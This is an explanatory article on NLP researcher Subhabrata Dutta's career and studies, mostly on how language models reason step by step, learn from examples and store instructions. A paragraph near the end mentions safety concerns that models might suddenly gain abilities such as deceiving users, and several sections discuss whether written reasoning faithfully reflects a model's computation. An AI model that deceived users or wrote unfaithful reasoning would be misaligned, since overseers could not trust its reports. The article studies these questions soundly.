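# Subhabrata Dutta: career and research on how language models reason

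## Who is Subhabrata Dutta, and how did he come to study language models?

Subhabrata Dutta is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He studies how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work through problems that take several steps. His main paper on the subject, from 2024, traces which internal components of a model produce its step-by-step reasoning. He previously studied arguments and conversations on social media, and switched to language model reasoning while in Tanmoy Chakraborty's group at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi). He then moved to Germany as a postdoctoral researcher in Iryna Gurevych's Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

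### Career and doctorate

dblp's *Subhabrata Dutta*, his page in a bibliography of computer science, begins with a 2017 conference paper on conversations among many people on social media. He wrote it with Dipankar Das of Jadavpur University in India. Chakraborty joined them in 2018 for a paper on the role each comment plays in a discussion, and the three went on to publish on conflict within online communities, on the rise and fall of engagement with a thread, and on persuasion. Papers about Twitter followed in 2021 and 2022, on the spread of hate speech and on detecting which side of an issue a tweet takes.

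Dutta completed his doctorate in 2023 with a thesis titled *Engagement to Persuasion: A Computational Study on Online Social Discourse*. The evidence points to Jadavpur University as the source of the degree, though people often attribute it to IIT Delhi. He still gave Jadavpur as his affiliation in March 2022, in a paper on the subject of his thesis, *Can Unsupervised Knowledge Transfer from Social Discussions Help Argument Mining?* (Dutta, Das and colleagues, 2022). By October 2023 he was listed under IIT Delhi in a paper on reasoning, *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023). Underline's conference biography, *Subhabrata Dutta*, gives his position at IIT Delhi as senior research associate, which is a job rather than a student position. It includes the title of his doctoral research but doesn't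 name the university.

The similar names of IIT Delhi and the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi), a separate university, may explain the mix-up. Chakraborty taught at IIIT Delhi from May 2017 until he moved to IIT Delhi in September 2022, according to IEEE TV's *Tanmoy Chakraborty*. His Laboratory for Computational Social Systems kept its name when he moved. The lab's website, LCS2, still listed it at IIIT Delhi in July 2022 and described it as a "multi-institute" group two years later. So for most of Dutta's doctoral years, his closest collaborator outside Jadavpur had no post at IIT Delhi either. Dutta's biographies don't name the university that awarded his doctorate, so Jadavpur is still an inference from affiliation lines and his long partnership with Das.

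The UKP Lab staff page of 19 April 2024 lists "Subhabrata Dutta PhD" among the postdoctoral researchers, so he probably arrived in Darmstadt between the autumn of 2023 and that spring. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026), on the automatic assessment of scientific writing, is the latest dated sign of his connection to the lab. It appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in the field, but a joint paper doesn't establish that he still held the post at the end of that year.

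### Some terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Part of that result comes from attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. In a sentence about Anna, a head can copy information about her to the position of a later "she". The other part comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

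In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Models that write one tend to do better on arithmetic and logic than models that answer immediately. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains behaviour like this by the internal components that cause it.

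### Predicting discussion and finding arguments

Reddit, the discussion site that supplied most of Dutta's early data, doesn't publish links between its users. Most methods for forecasting how a post will spread depend on such links. In *Deep Exogenous and Endogenous Influence Combination for Social Chatter Intensity Prediction*, Dutta, Masud and colleagues (2020) therefore used a post's text, the news at the time, and recent posts by Reddit users to try to predict how many comments it would get.

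Their system, ChatterNet, divides time into one-minute intervals and turns the news articles and posts that arrive in each interval into numerical features. Two recurrent networks keep running summaries of the news and of the posts. These summaries adjust the filters that process the next post, so the same text can receive a high forecast on one day and a low one on another. ChatterNet scales the result to how busy the forum has been, and one version also uses the comments that arrive in the first hour. It predicts ln(1 + *C*), where *C* is the number of comments up to 30 days after the post, so an error of a given size means the forecast is off by roughly the same factor for small and large threads.

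Dutta and his co-authors trained ChatterNet on Reddit data from October 2018 and tested it on November's, which held 1.3 million posts from 43 forums. Its average percentage error was 33.1 without any comments and 25.9 with an hour of them. The next best method on that measure, designed for retweets, had an error of 35.2 after an hour, but its rank correlation with the true order of the posts was only 0.07, compared with ChatterNet's 0.44. The comparison somewhat favors ChatterNet, because the other methods were built for networks with visible ties. With 24 hours of comments, the retweet method did better than ChatterNet's one-hour forecast.

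When the authors removed the news from the system, the error of the forecast made before any comments rose from 33.1 to 37.0. Removing the earlier posts instead raised it to 38.5, and removing both raised it to 195. Overall, then, either source can largely replace the other, but individual forums differ a good deal. On the politics forum, with an hour of comments, removing the news raised the error from 23.4 to 38.1, while removing the earlier posts raised it only to 25.6. On AskReddit, where users ask each other questions, the earlier posts mattered slightly more than the news.

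In his 2022 paper with Das, Dutta turned from the volume of a discussion to its content. The paper dealt with argument mining, the task of identifying the claims and premises (the reasons given for a claim) in a text and working out how they support or attack one another. Human annotation is slow, and the researchers had only 113 annotated threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They had much more unannotated discussion from the same forum, with over 293,000 comments.

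To use the raw text, Dutta and colleagues took models that learn by filling in words hidden anywhere in a passage, and continued training them on ChangeMyView. They hid words that signal a move in an argument, such as "I think", "so" and "if", rather than hiding words at random, as is usual. Restoring "I think" requires a model to detect that an opinion follows, and restoring "so" and "if" in one sentence requires it to detect that one statement depends on another. The choice of markers followed a 2015 study that Gurevych co-wrote years before Dutta joined her lab.

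They then put the second task, naming the relation between two statements, into the same form. The prompt gives the thread, the first user's statement, three blanks, and the second user's statement. In one example, the specially trained model filled the blanks with "I", "disagree", "I", while the original model filled them with two spaces and a full stop. A small added layer uses the model's internal vectors at the blanks to classify the relation as one of five types.

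The special training helped more with some tasks than others. For finding claims and premises, it raised the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses) from 0.56 to 0.59. Older systems scored about 0.22, so most of the improvement over them came from using a stronger pretrained model. The gain was larger for relations, where F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with 80 percent of the annotated data used for training. Hiding random words in the same threads gave only 0.61, so the gain came from the choice of words to hide rather than from exposure to Reddit alone. On scientific papers, the special training made little difference to relations, and for components it helped with one category and slightly hurt two others. These results only weakly support the claim that the knowledge transfers across domains.

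### Redesigning the transformer

Between these two papers Dutta did his first work on the architecture itself. In a standard transformer, each attention head at each layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three different projections of the vectors that enter the layer, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of each vector in *Q* and *K*. The product of *Q* and *K* scores every token against every other, softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the weights determine how much of each token's content in *V* the head copies to each position. For *n* tokens this takes on the order of *n*² comparisons, and every layer repeats them with parameters of its own.

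Dutta, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems*, took up an analogy from earlier research that treats each token's vector as a particle and depth in the network as time. A particle *x<sub>i</sub>* in a system **x** of interacting particles moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F(x_i, \mathbf{x}, t) + G(x_i, t)$$

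Here *F*, the influence of the other particles, corresponds to attention, and *G*, the particle's independent motion, corresponds to the feed-forward network. One transformer layer is then one small step in a numerical solution of the equation. If that is right, the attention patterns of successive layers belong to a single process, and computing each from scratch is wasteful.

Their model, TransEvolve, scores the tokens against each other once, at the start. At layer *l* it uses

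$$\text{softmax}\left(A_0 + A_1T^{l\top} + T^lA_2 + A_3(T^l \odot T^l)\right)$$

where *A*₀ holds the initial scores, *T<sup>l</sup>* is a short vector built from sines and cosines of the depth with learned weights, and the remaining terms correct the scores for depth at little cost. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.) On a standard test of English-to-French translation, TransEvolve scored 1.4 points higher than the basic transformer on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, with 10 percent fewer parameters. On classification and long-sequence tasks it beat the transformer with half the parameters and more than three times the training speed.

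The saving also limits the model, because the attention weights depend only on the input and the depth. A head late in the stack cannot change where it attends based on what earlier layers have computed. That seems like a serious restriction for problems where one step depends on the result of another. The models in Dutta's later work on reasoning are standard transformers.

### The turn to reasoning

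By 2023 many researchers were trying to get better reasoning out of models that they could not retrain, because companies sold access to the models and kept the weights. A common approach was to ask the model to break a hard problem into easier ones and then solve those. Juneja and colleagues argued that breaking up and solving are separate skills and gave them to separate models. Their method, DaSLaM, pairs a large "solver" with a much smaller "decomposer" of 13 billion parameters, and it works in four steps:

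1. The solver answers the question with a chain of thought, perhaps wrongly.
2. The decomposer receives the question along with this attempt, and writes a list of subquestions.
3. The solver answers the subquestions in order, and each answer joins the prompt.
4. The original question comes again at the end, and the solver answers it with all of this in view.

The decomposer learned in two stages. It first learned to imitate 7,000 sets of subquestions that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, had written for problems with known solutions. In one of these problems, 3 of the 15 boots on a field belong to Jake, and the task is to find the probability that none of his are among 4 taken at random. The first subquestions are how many boots Jake owned and how many were on the field.

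The second stage used policy-gradient learning, a form of trial and error in which the model produces an output, receives a score, and shifts towards outputs that score well. The decomposer wrote subquestions and the solver worked through them. The score depended on whether the subquestions covered the people, objects and numbers in the problem, and whether the solver's replies answered the subquestions. It also depended on whether the solver put its operations in the right order, came closer to the reference solution in its reasoning than on its first attempt, and reached the correct final answer. This training doesn't require access to the solver's weights, so a decomposer trained with one solver can work with another.

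With text-davinci-003 as the solver, accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, rose from 41.6 percent with a plain chain of thought to 54.5 percent when a small trained decomposer wrote the subquestions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 50.4 with worked examples in its prompt, but it stayed ahead on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 35.7 to 30.2. All these models are long out of date, and the comparisons within the experiment are now more useful than the comparison with GPT-4. When text-davinci-003 wrote the subquestions, it scored only 45.4 on AQuA, so training a small decomposer helped more than prompting a far larger one. Hiding the solver's first attempt from the decomposer lowered accuracy slightly on AQuA, from 54.5 to 53.2, but much more on number theory, from 26.1 to 18.4. JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, was a harder test because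 the decomposer had trained on problems from AQuA and MATH but not from JEEBench. The solver's score there rose from about 10, roughly chance level, to about 22 in both physics and mathematics.

Dutta and his coauthors observed that DaSLaM gives the solver no new knowledge, and they suggested that existing models have abilities that ordinary prompting leaves unused. The boots example slightly complicates this. One of its later subquestions asks for the chance of picking "one of the 12 boots not owned by Jake", which gives the solver an intermediate result. A decomposer that learned from such examples may sometimes do part of the solving. The decomposer also wrote all its subquestions in advance and could not revise them when an answer was wrong, a weakness the researchers acknowledged.

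Dutta, Singh and colleagues trained small models to translate word problems into formal expressions for a separate program to solve in *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning* (2023). This raised the accuracy of one model with 6 billion parameters by 30.65 percentage points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. In *LM2* (2024), Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty added a third model to the solver and decomposer to check each intermediate answer, and reported a gain of 8.1 percent over the best earlier method on MATH. Tanwar, Dutta and colleagues studied in-context learning across languages in *Multilingual LLMs are Better Cross-lingual In-context Learners with Alignment* (2023). They showed that examples in one language help a model classify text in another far more when the examples resemble that text in meaning and the prompt spells out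 how the task carries over. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2023 for this finding.

### Collaborators

Author lists show who worked with Dutta and when, but seldom who had which idea. Das worked with him from the start and co-wrote the discussion papers, but none of the reasoning papers. Chakraborty has worked with him since 2018. Dutta moved to language models in Chakraborty's lab, and Chakraborty was the corresponding author for DaSLaM. In 2023 the two wrote a short essay on ChatGPT. Gurevych is listed as a co-author in dblp from August 2024, first on a paper about cooperation between people and AI and then on studies of what happens inside models when they learn from examples or recall facts. The two groups have stayed in touch, and from May 2025 Gurevych hosted Chakraborty in Darmstadt on a Humboldt fellowship.

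Soumen Chakrabarti of IIT Bombay worked on both halves of Dutta's research, co-authoring ChatterNet in 2020, TransEvolve in 2021 and DaSLaM in 2023. Joykirat Singh joined the collaboration with the paper on symbolic solvers. A few months later, in February 2024, Dutta, Singh, Chakrabarti and Chakraborty released their study of the mechanism behind chain-of-thought reasoning.

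## What did he and his co-authors find inside a model that reasons step by step?

A chain of thought usually improves a model's answers, but the model might work out each answer from the question alone, without using the steps it writes. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence inside the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They found that the model draws on the question and its own earlier steps at the same time, and that its attention heads change their role about halfway through the layers.

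### The model and the puzzles

Much earlier work of this kind studied toy models or GPT-2, which are too small to reason well in steps. Larger models reason better but are harder to analyze. When researchers switch off one component, others often compensate, so the first looks unimportant. Llama-2 7B was something of a compromise. It can write a usable chain of thought, and it has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

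Another problem with ordinary questions is that a model may have memorized the answers in training. Dutta and his co-authors avoided this by using PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles by Abulhair Saparov and He He about invented creatures. One puzzle gives the facts "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus" and asks whether Max is bright. A model can't have learned about tumpuses in training, so it has to take the facts from the prompt. Dutta and his co-authors could therefore also focus on attention heads, since feed-forward networks hold much of a model's factual memory and should matter less here.

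The prompt began with six solved puzzles, so that the model would follow a fixed format. The authors could then split its reply into ten subtasks, numbered 0 to 9. Five are decisions about which name comes next, three copy a fact from the puzzle, and two are "inductions", which join two facts into a new one. (A logician would call this deduction.)

The example has ten subtasks, numbered 0 to 9. The model first has to choose "Max" (0) and copy "lempus" to complete the sentence (1). It moves on to "Lempuses" (2) and copies "tumpuses" (3). It then returns to "Max" (4) and has to produce "tumpus" (5), although "Max is a tumpus" isn't in the puzzle. Next it picks "Tumpuses" (6), copies "bright" (7), returns to "Max" (8) and concludes "bright" (9). The verdict, "True", comes afterwards and isn't one of the subtasks.

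Llama-2 7B got every step and the verdict right on only 35.9 percent of these puzzles. The figure rose to 52.5 percent on puzzles that use real words in false statements, such as that vertebrates are carnivores. When the authors removed heads, they measured accuracy on the cases that the full model had got right. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model succeeds than of why it usually fails.

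### Which heads matter

To find the important heads, the authors used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Given "John and Mary went to the park. John passed the bottle to", a model should continue with "Mary". If "Anne" replaces "Mary" in the prompt, the continuation changes to "Anne". Researchers can run the changed prompt, insert a value saved from the original run, and see whether the model continues with "Mary" again. If it does, the part of the model that produced the value carries the name.

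For decision subtasks, the authors first recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, *P*<sub>org</sub>. They then knocked out all the heads at the last token, which gave a lower probability, *P*<sub>corrupt</sub>. Finally they restored a single head *h* and measured the probability again, as *P*<sub>patched</sub>. The head's importance is

$$\mu_{\text{Decision}}(h) = \frac{P_{\text{org}} - P_{\text{corrupt}}}{P_{\text{org}} - P_{\text{patched}}}$$

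A head that restores nothing scores 1, and the score rises as the head brings the probability back towards its original level. If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring the head raised it to 0.5, the score would be 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. For copying, the score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the word it should copy. For induction, restoring the head repairs some share of the damage to the model's full set of next-token probabilities, and the score is that share averaged over three positions in the puzzle.

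To knock out a head, Dutta and his co-authors replaced its output with an average taken over the puzzles with false statements, because setting the output to zero disrupted the model too broadly. This average probably preserves what all the puzzles have in common, including their format. A head that does something useful can therefore look dispensable because its average output is good enough.

Most of the important heads were important for deciding, copying and induction alike, rather than each subtask having its own group of heads. The heads that the authors chose by induction score worked well on every subtask, and fewer of them were needed. The authors explain that induction already includes the other two skills. To get from "Max is a lempus" to "Max is a tumpus", the model has to pick out the fact about lempuses and copy its last word. The authors connect this to induction heads, which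 earlier researchers had found in small models. Those heads work together to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it.

The table gives the number of heads left for each subtask after the authors removed the less important ones. Accuracy is the share of the full model's correct predictions that the reduced model also got right.

| Subtask | Type | Next word in the example | Heads kept, of 1,024 | Accuracy |
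|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decision | Max | 549 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Copying | lempus | 470 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Decision | Lempuses | 407 | 0.96 |
| 3 | Copying | tumpuses | 407 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Decision | Max | 470 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Induction | tumpus | 549 | 0.93 |
| 6 | Decision | Tumpuses | 549 | 0.94 |
| 7 | Copying | bright | 407 | 0.88 |
| 8 | Decision | Max | 407 | 0.95 |
| 9 | Induction | bright | 361 | 0.91 |

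The authors summarise this as about 400 heads keeping more than 90 percent of the accuracy. That is true of subtasks 2, 3, 8 and 9, but the average number of heads is about 458. Removing heads hurt performance most on subtasks 0 and 5. At subtask 0 the model has little information about where to start, and subtask 5 is the first real inference. Subtask 9 is also an inference, but its answer already appears in the question.

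Each row also describes a single step with its own selection of heads, so the experiment doesn't show that any one set of 400 could produce a whole chain. Some overlap between such large groups is unsurprising, because two random sets of 450 heads would share about 200.

Dutta and his co-authors also chose the heads in an odd way, keeping those whose induction scores were furthest from the average in either direction. A high score can reasonably be taken as a sign of importance, but a low one means that restoring the head repaired little. The justification for keeping the low-scoring heads is the reduced model's accuracy, since the score itself gives no reason to keep them.

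### A change halfway through the layers

Dutta and his co-authors next tested whether the model connects names that belong together, such as "lempus" and "tumpus". They used probing, which means training a small separate classifier to recover some fact from a model's internal vectors. Their classifier took the residual-stream vectors of two names from the same layer and labelled the pair as related ("A is B"), negatively related ("A is not B") or unrelated. They trained it on 28,392 pairs and tested it on 9,204 pairs with different invented names, so memorising names wouldn't help.

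A linear classifier failed at this, but a small neural network succeeded, performing best between layers 10 and 15. Its peak accuracy was about the same when the prompt contained no solved puzzles. The authors concluded that heads in the first half of the model move information between related names in a non-linear way.

I'd put little weight on the non-linear part.

The linear classifier adds a score for the first vector to a score for the second, so it can't detect whether the two match, however simply the model stores the relation. The neural network may also have been helped by how close the names were in the text. Related names appeared in the same sentence, while unrelated ones came from separate groups of facts, so the network could have partly learned which words were near each other.

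For the rest of the analysis, the authors relied on the logit lens. This method takes a vector from inside the model and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a prediction, which shows the token the vector most favours. They applied it to the output of every head and checked how often the favoured token followed the current one somewhere in the prompt. When the names are invented, a match should mean that the head is using the prompt rather than associations learned in training. Matches became much more common after layer 16. The heads that favoured the correct next word at the end of the text, which the authors call answer-writing heads, also appeared only from about that layer on.

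The authors call this change the functional rift. In the first half of the layers, associations from training dominate and information spreads between related names. In the second half, the prompt has more influence than those associations, and several heads write the answer. But two of the three pieces of evidence depend on the logit lens, which interprets every layer as if it were the last. An early head could carry the answer in a form that the lens doesn't detect, so the change may be less sharp than it looks.

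### Where the answers come from

The authors then worked backwards from the answer-writing heads. For each one, they found the position it attended to most, used the logit lens to see what that position held, and looked for the earlier heads that put it there. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token.

In one puzzle, Stella is an impus and an impus is a jompus. At subtask 5, the model has to complete "Stella is" with "jompus". Three attention heads produced the beginning of that word. Four heads had taken it from the question, and four from the sentence the model had just written.

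Across the puzzles, the source of the answer depended on the subtask. For subtasks 0 to 3, the answer isn't yet in the model's reply, so it has to come from the question, as it does for 6 and 7. For subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9, some attention heads took it from the reply, and more did so at subtask 5 than at the other three. Other heads took the right word from the wrong place, the solved puzzles at the start of the prompt, where the same name plays a different part. These heads were mostly in the first half of the layers, and fewer of them appeared as the reply went on.

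The authors regard this as strong evidence that models use their own written steps. It shows that information from those steps reaches the heads that write the answer. But the authors traced all the routes without disabling any, because other heads might have taken over, so they didn't find out whether an error in one step would change the next. They also didn't trace the final verdict, which is what most people mean by "answer" when they ask whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning.

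Written reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The parallel routes aren't evidence of that either, because a head that takes "jompus" from the question uses the same fact that the model has just copied into its reply. A real shortcut would reach the answer about Stella without first establishing that she is a jompus, and the study didn't test for one.

The evidence also comes from one model, one puzzle format and prompts with solved examples, whereas *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, a 2025 mechanistic study, covered six models and nine datasets. Dutta and his co-authors acknowledged that free-form reasoning could involve more complicated mechanisms. They also noted that feed-forward networks, which they left out, store patterns of language as well as facts. In Darmstadt, Dutta helped question the linear assumptions behind patching in *Patches of Nonlinearity*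 (2026).

### Editing a model by rotating its heads

Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024) put the functional rift to practical use in *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models*, which introduced TaRot, a way to adapt a model to a task without retraining its weights. They argue that each head stores many associations between words, some of which interfere with a given task. There are far more associations than heads, so switching off a head removes useful associations along with harmful ones.

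TaRot rotates the heads' outputs instead. It splits the combined output of a layer's heads into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*x*, *y*) by an angle *θ*:

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$$

The rotation changes which tokens the output favours but keeps its overall size. TaRot rotates only the first half of the layers, because the 2024 study found associations from training there. A model with *L* layers and vectors of length *d* therefore needs *dL*/4 angles. TaRot finds them by Bayesian optimisation, which tries some angles, measures the results and uses them to choose the next ones to try. TaRot needs only 6 to 20 labelled examples.

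TaRot raised Llama 3 8B's average F1 score on five classification tasks from 0.52 to 0.67 with no examples in the prompt, and from 0.65 to 0.74 with six. Scaling the heads down instead of rotating them lowered the no-example score to 0.44, which fits the argument about overlapping associations.

In the 2024 preprint, the average gains across models were 23.81 percent without examples and 11.15 percent with them. In the version published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, *Data-scarce Behavior Editing of Language Models*, they were 15.6 and 14 percent. The 15.6 percent figure seems more plausible than 23.81, since the gains listed for the four models in the preprint average about 18 percent. These results don't confirm the functional rift, which would require a comparison with rotations in the second half of the layers.

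### Later tests of written reasoning

In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite the 2024 study as evidence that a written chain captures only part of what happens inside a model. Their reading goes further than the original results. They use "functional rift" for the gap between a model's parallel internal processing and its step-by-step text, whereas the 2024 study used it for a change between layers. They also describe the model as trying to solve the problem directly from the question, but the heads in the 2024 study collected individual words from the question, which is much less than solving the puzzle.

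Other researchers have tested more directly whether answers depend on written steps. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the internal vectors at the tokens of a chain of thought with vectors from a run without one. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the reference answer, compared with replacing vectors at random positions. In most of their 11 models, the chain mattered in only a few layers, but the location of those layers varied, from the first three in DialoGPT-large to near the last in phi-1.5. The halfway point in Llama-2 7B may therefore be particular to that model, although the two studies measure different things. The layer-by-layer comparison used only 20 questions. A weak effect in a late layer also doesn't prove that the model didn't use its chain, because earlier layers may already have moved the information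 elsewhere.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a model's written reasoning. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, changed one written step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The two sets had different kinds of errors. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in both, the figure was still 3.9 percent for GSM8K and was 64.5 percent for the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

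Parallel routes would help explain this pattern. A model can work out the answer to an easy problem from the question even if a written step is wrong, but it depends more on the written steps when the problem is hard. Jia and Mu didn't trace the routes, and they measured only whether the steps affect the answer, not whether they describe the model's internal computation. Their automatic labels also exaggerated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. Human annotators who checked a random sample put the rate there at 24 percent, compared with 44 percent from the labels, though the lower figure was still above the rates on the easier sets.

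Models trained specifically for reasoning behave somewhat differently. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B followed the inserted errors in only 16.8 percent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to a checking habit learned in training. A model that notices and corrects a wrong step is still using its written reasoning, so a low rate doesn't mean that it ignores the text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues likewise found that the chain had a stronger effect in Phi-4-mini-reasoning than in phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but lacks the same specialised training.

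The chains of these models are also much longer than the five sentences that Llama-2 7B wrote. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a larger DeepSeek model, averaging 144 sentences each. They restarted the model 100 times from each sentence and compared its final answers with those it reached when they replaced that sentence with a different one. Sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier idea changed the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. The fixed format of the 2024 puzzles left little room for planning or going back on ideas. Bogdan and colleagues argue that methods that examine one prediction at a time are too fine-grained for such models.

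The heads may differ too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that training for reasoning produces new specialised attention heads. Training on worked solutions steadily adds stable heads, while a common form of reinforcement learning activates a few at a time and then drops many of them as the model's rewards change.

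## What has his work in Darmstadt shown about how models use examples and instructions?

In the 2024 puzzles, Llama-2 picked up the required format from six solved examples in its prompt. At the UKP Lab, Dutta studied how models learn from such examples and how they follow instructions, co-authoring the main paper on each topic. The paper on examples, with Jingcheng Niu as first author, found that learning from them goes beyond recalling training data but doesn't amount to following a general rule. The paper on instructions, with Irina Bigoulaeva as first author, found that a model condenses an instruction into internal vectors before it reads the question. It also raised doubts about judging a model's components one at a time, as Dutta had done in 2024.

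### Memorisation or algorithm?

Researchers disagree about what in-context learning is. Some suspect it is memorisation, because models train on so much of the web that test questions may be in the training text. Golchin and colleagues reported in 2024 that when examples in the prompt helped, performance was closely correlated with how much the model had memorised. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that in-context learning is close to a symbolic algorithm, a rule that treats all symbols alike. In their account, induction heads can continue a repeated pattern of A followed by B, whatever A and B are.

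In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues tested both views on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released copies saved throughout training, so the researchers could also follow how the ability developed. They designed six tasks and ran 1,000 examples of each. Four tasks use randomly chosen tokens, so the sequences almost certainly don't occur in the training data. The other two, single-word translation and a counterfactual in which two countries swap capitals, require stored knowledge.

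The simplest task is copying. A prompt might read "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids", and the correct next token is "node", because "node" followed "Category 40 ids" the first time. When the pattern and the gap were each ten tokens long, the 14-million-parameter model was right 3.0 percent of the time and the 160-million model 51.8 percent. The 410-million model reached 99.3 percent and the largest 99.9, and memorised sequences can't explain those scores.

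The largest model did much worse on some versions of the other random-token tasks:

| Task | Easier version | Accuracy (%) | Harder version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a pattern interrupted by random tokens | 5 interrupting tokens | 84.4 | 10 interrupting tokens | 70.7 |
| Give the token at a fixed position in a list of four | Last position | 90.1 | Second position | 22.4 |
| Label a sequence by which of two tokens it contains | No distracting tokens | 99.4 | 10 distracting tokens | 66.9 |

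The list task is the most informative. Picking one of the four tokens at random would give 25 percent accuracy, so the model had learned essentially nothing about the second position. A rule such as "take the *n*th item" should work equally well at every position in the list.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether copying depends on how common the tokens are. They couldn't count tokens across the whole training set, so they used each token's number in the model's vocabulary as a stand-in. The procedure that builds the vocabulary generally adds common character sequences first, so a high number suggests a rare token. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 for the largest model. The researchers take this as direct evidence against the claim that copying works for any tokens A and B.

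That conclusion is probably too strong. Ordinary whole words gave better results than tokens from any range of vocabulary numbers, including the lowest, so something besides frequency matters, perhaps whether a token is a complete word. A model may also have poorly trained vectors for rare tokens, and even an exact copying rule will make mistakes if its inputs can't be distinguished. The results on list positions are harder to reconcile with a symbolic algorithm.

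More training didn't remove the frequency effect. The strength of the correlation was about 0.95 when copying first appeared, around training step 1,000. It fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The gap between common and rare tokens was also similar across model sizes, so Niu and colleagues argue that scaling won't close it. They say the same of the gap between easy and hard versions of a task, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. With ten interrupting tokens, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 88.7 percent, while a Pythia model twelve times its size scored 70.7 percent.

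### Can developers see an ability coming?

The researchers then looked for a sign of this development inside the largest Pythia model. Only some directions in its 5,120-dimensional residual stream carry the answer. To find them, the researchers applied singular value decomposition to the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. This gave them 5,120 directions, and they measured how strongly each one favoured the correct answer at successive points in training.

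The strongest direction peaked around training step 1,000. The number of directions above a fixed threshold peaked later, around step 20,000, then declined towards a stable level. So the model seems to spread the answer over many directions at first and then settle on fewer. All six tasks followed this pattern, although the model learned copying early, improved at translation gradually and fluctuated on the counterfactuals.

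Niu and colleagues suggest that these internal changes underlie the model's growing ability to generalise, because the two peaks coincide with turning points in the frequency effect. They didn't alter any of the directions to see whether performance changed, so the evidence is a match in timing. Because the pattern is uniform, the curve is also of limited use as a warning sign. If it looks the same for a task the model has mastered and one it still gets wrong, researchers can't use it to tell which abilities the model has.

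The authors see a safety benefit in abilities that develop predictably. Some safety researchers worry that harmful abilities, such as deceiving users, could appear suddenly as models grow. Others worry that a model could pick up new abilities from a prompt after developers have finished testing it. The authors answer the first worry by noting that translation improved smoothly with model size, following a curve they could fit. They answer the second by arguing that in-context learning remains tied to the statistics of the training data, and they conjecture that this sets an upper limit on what a prompt can add.

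This is only modestly reassuring, because Dutta and his colleagues fitted the curve to models they had already tested, and translating single words is very different from deception. Copying, however, appeared abruptly between training steps 512 and 1,000, even on a continuous measure that should reveal gradual progress. They suggest that copies of the model saved more often during training might show a smoother rise, but Pythia has none between those two steps.

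### How a model stores an instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model processes an instruction together with the query or first forms a compact representation of the instruction. They studied the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. They compared the base model, a version trained further on example responses, and a third trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

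Their main tasks came in pairs with the same query and different instructions. Given an animal, for instance, the model had to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. To find where the model holds the instruction, they used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on the instruction and the animal, and saved the residual-stream vector at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop.
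2. They ran it again on the animal alone, with a filler token in place of the instruction.
3. They inserted the saved vector at the filler token and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens.

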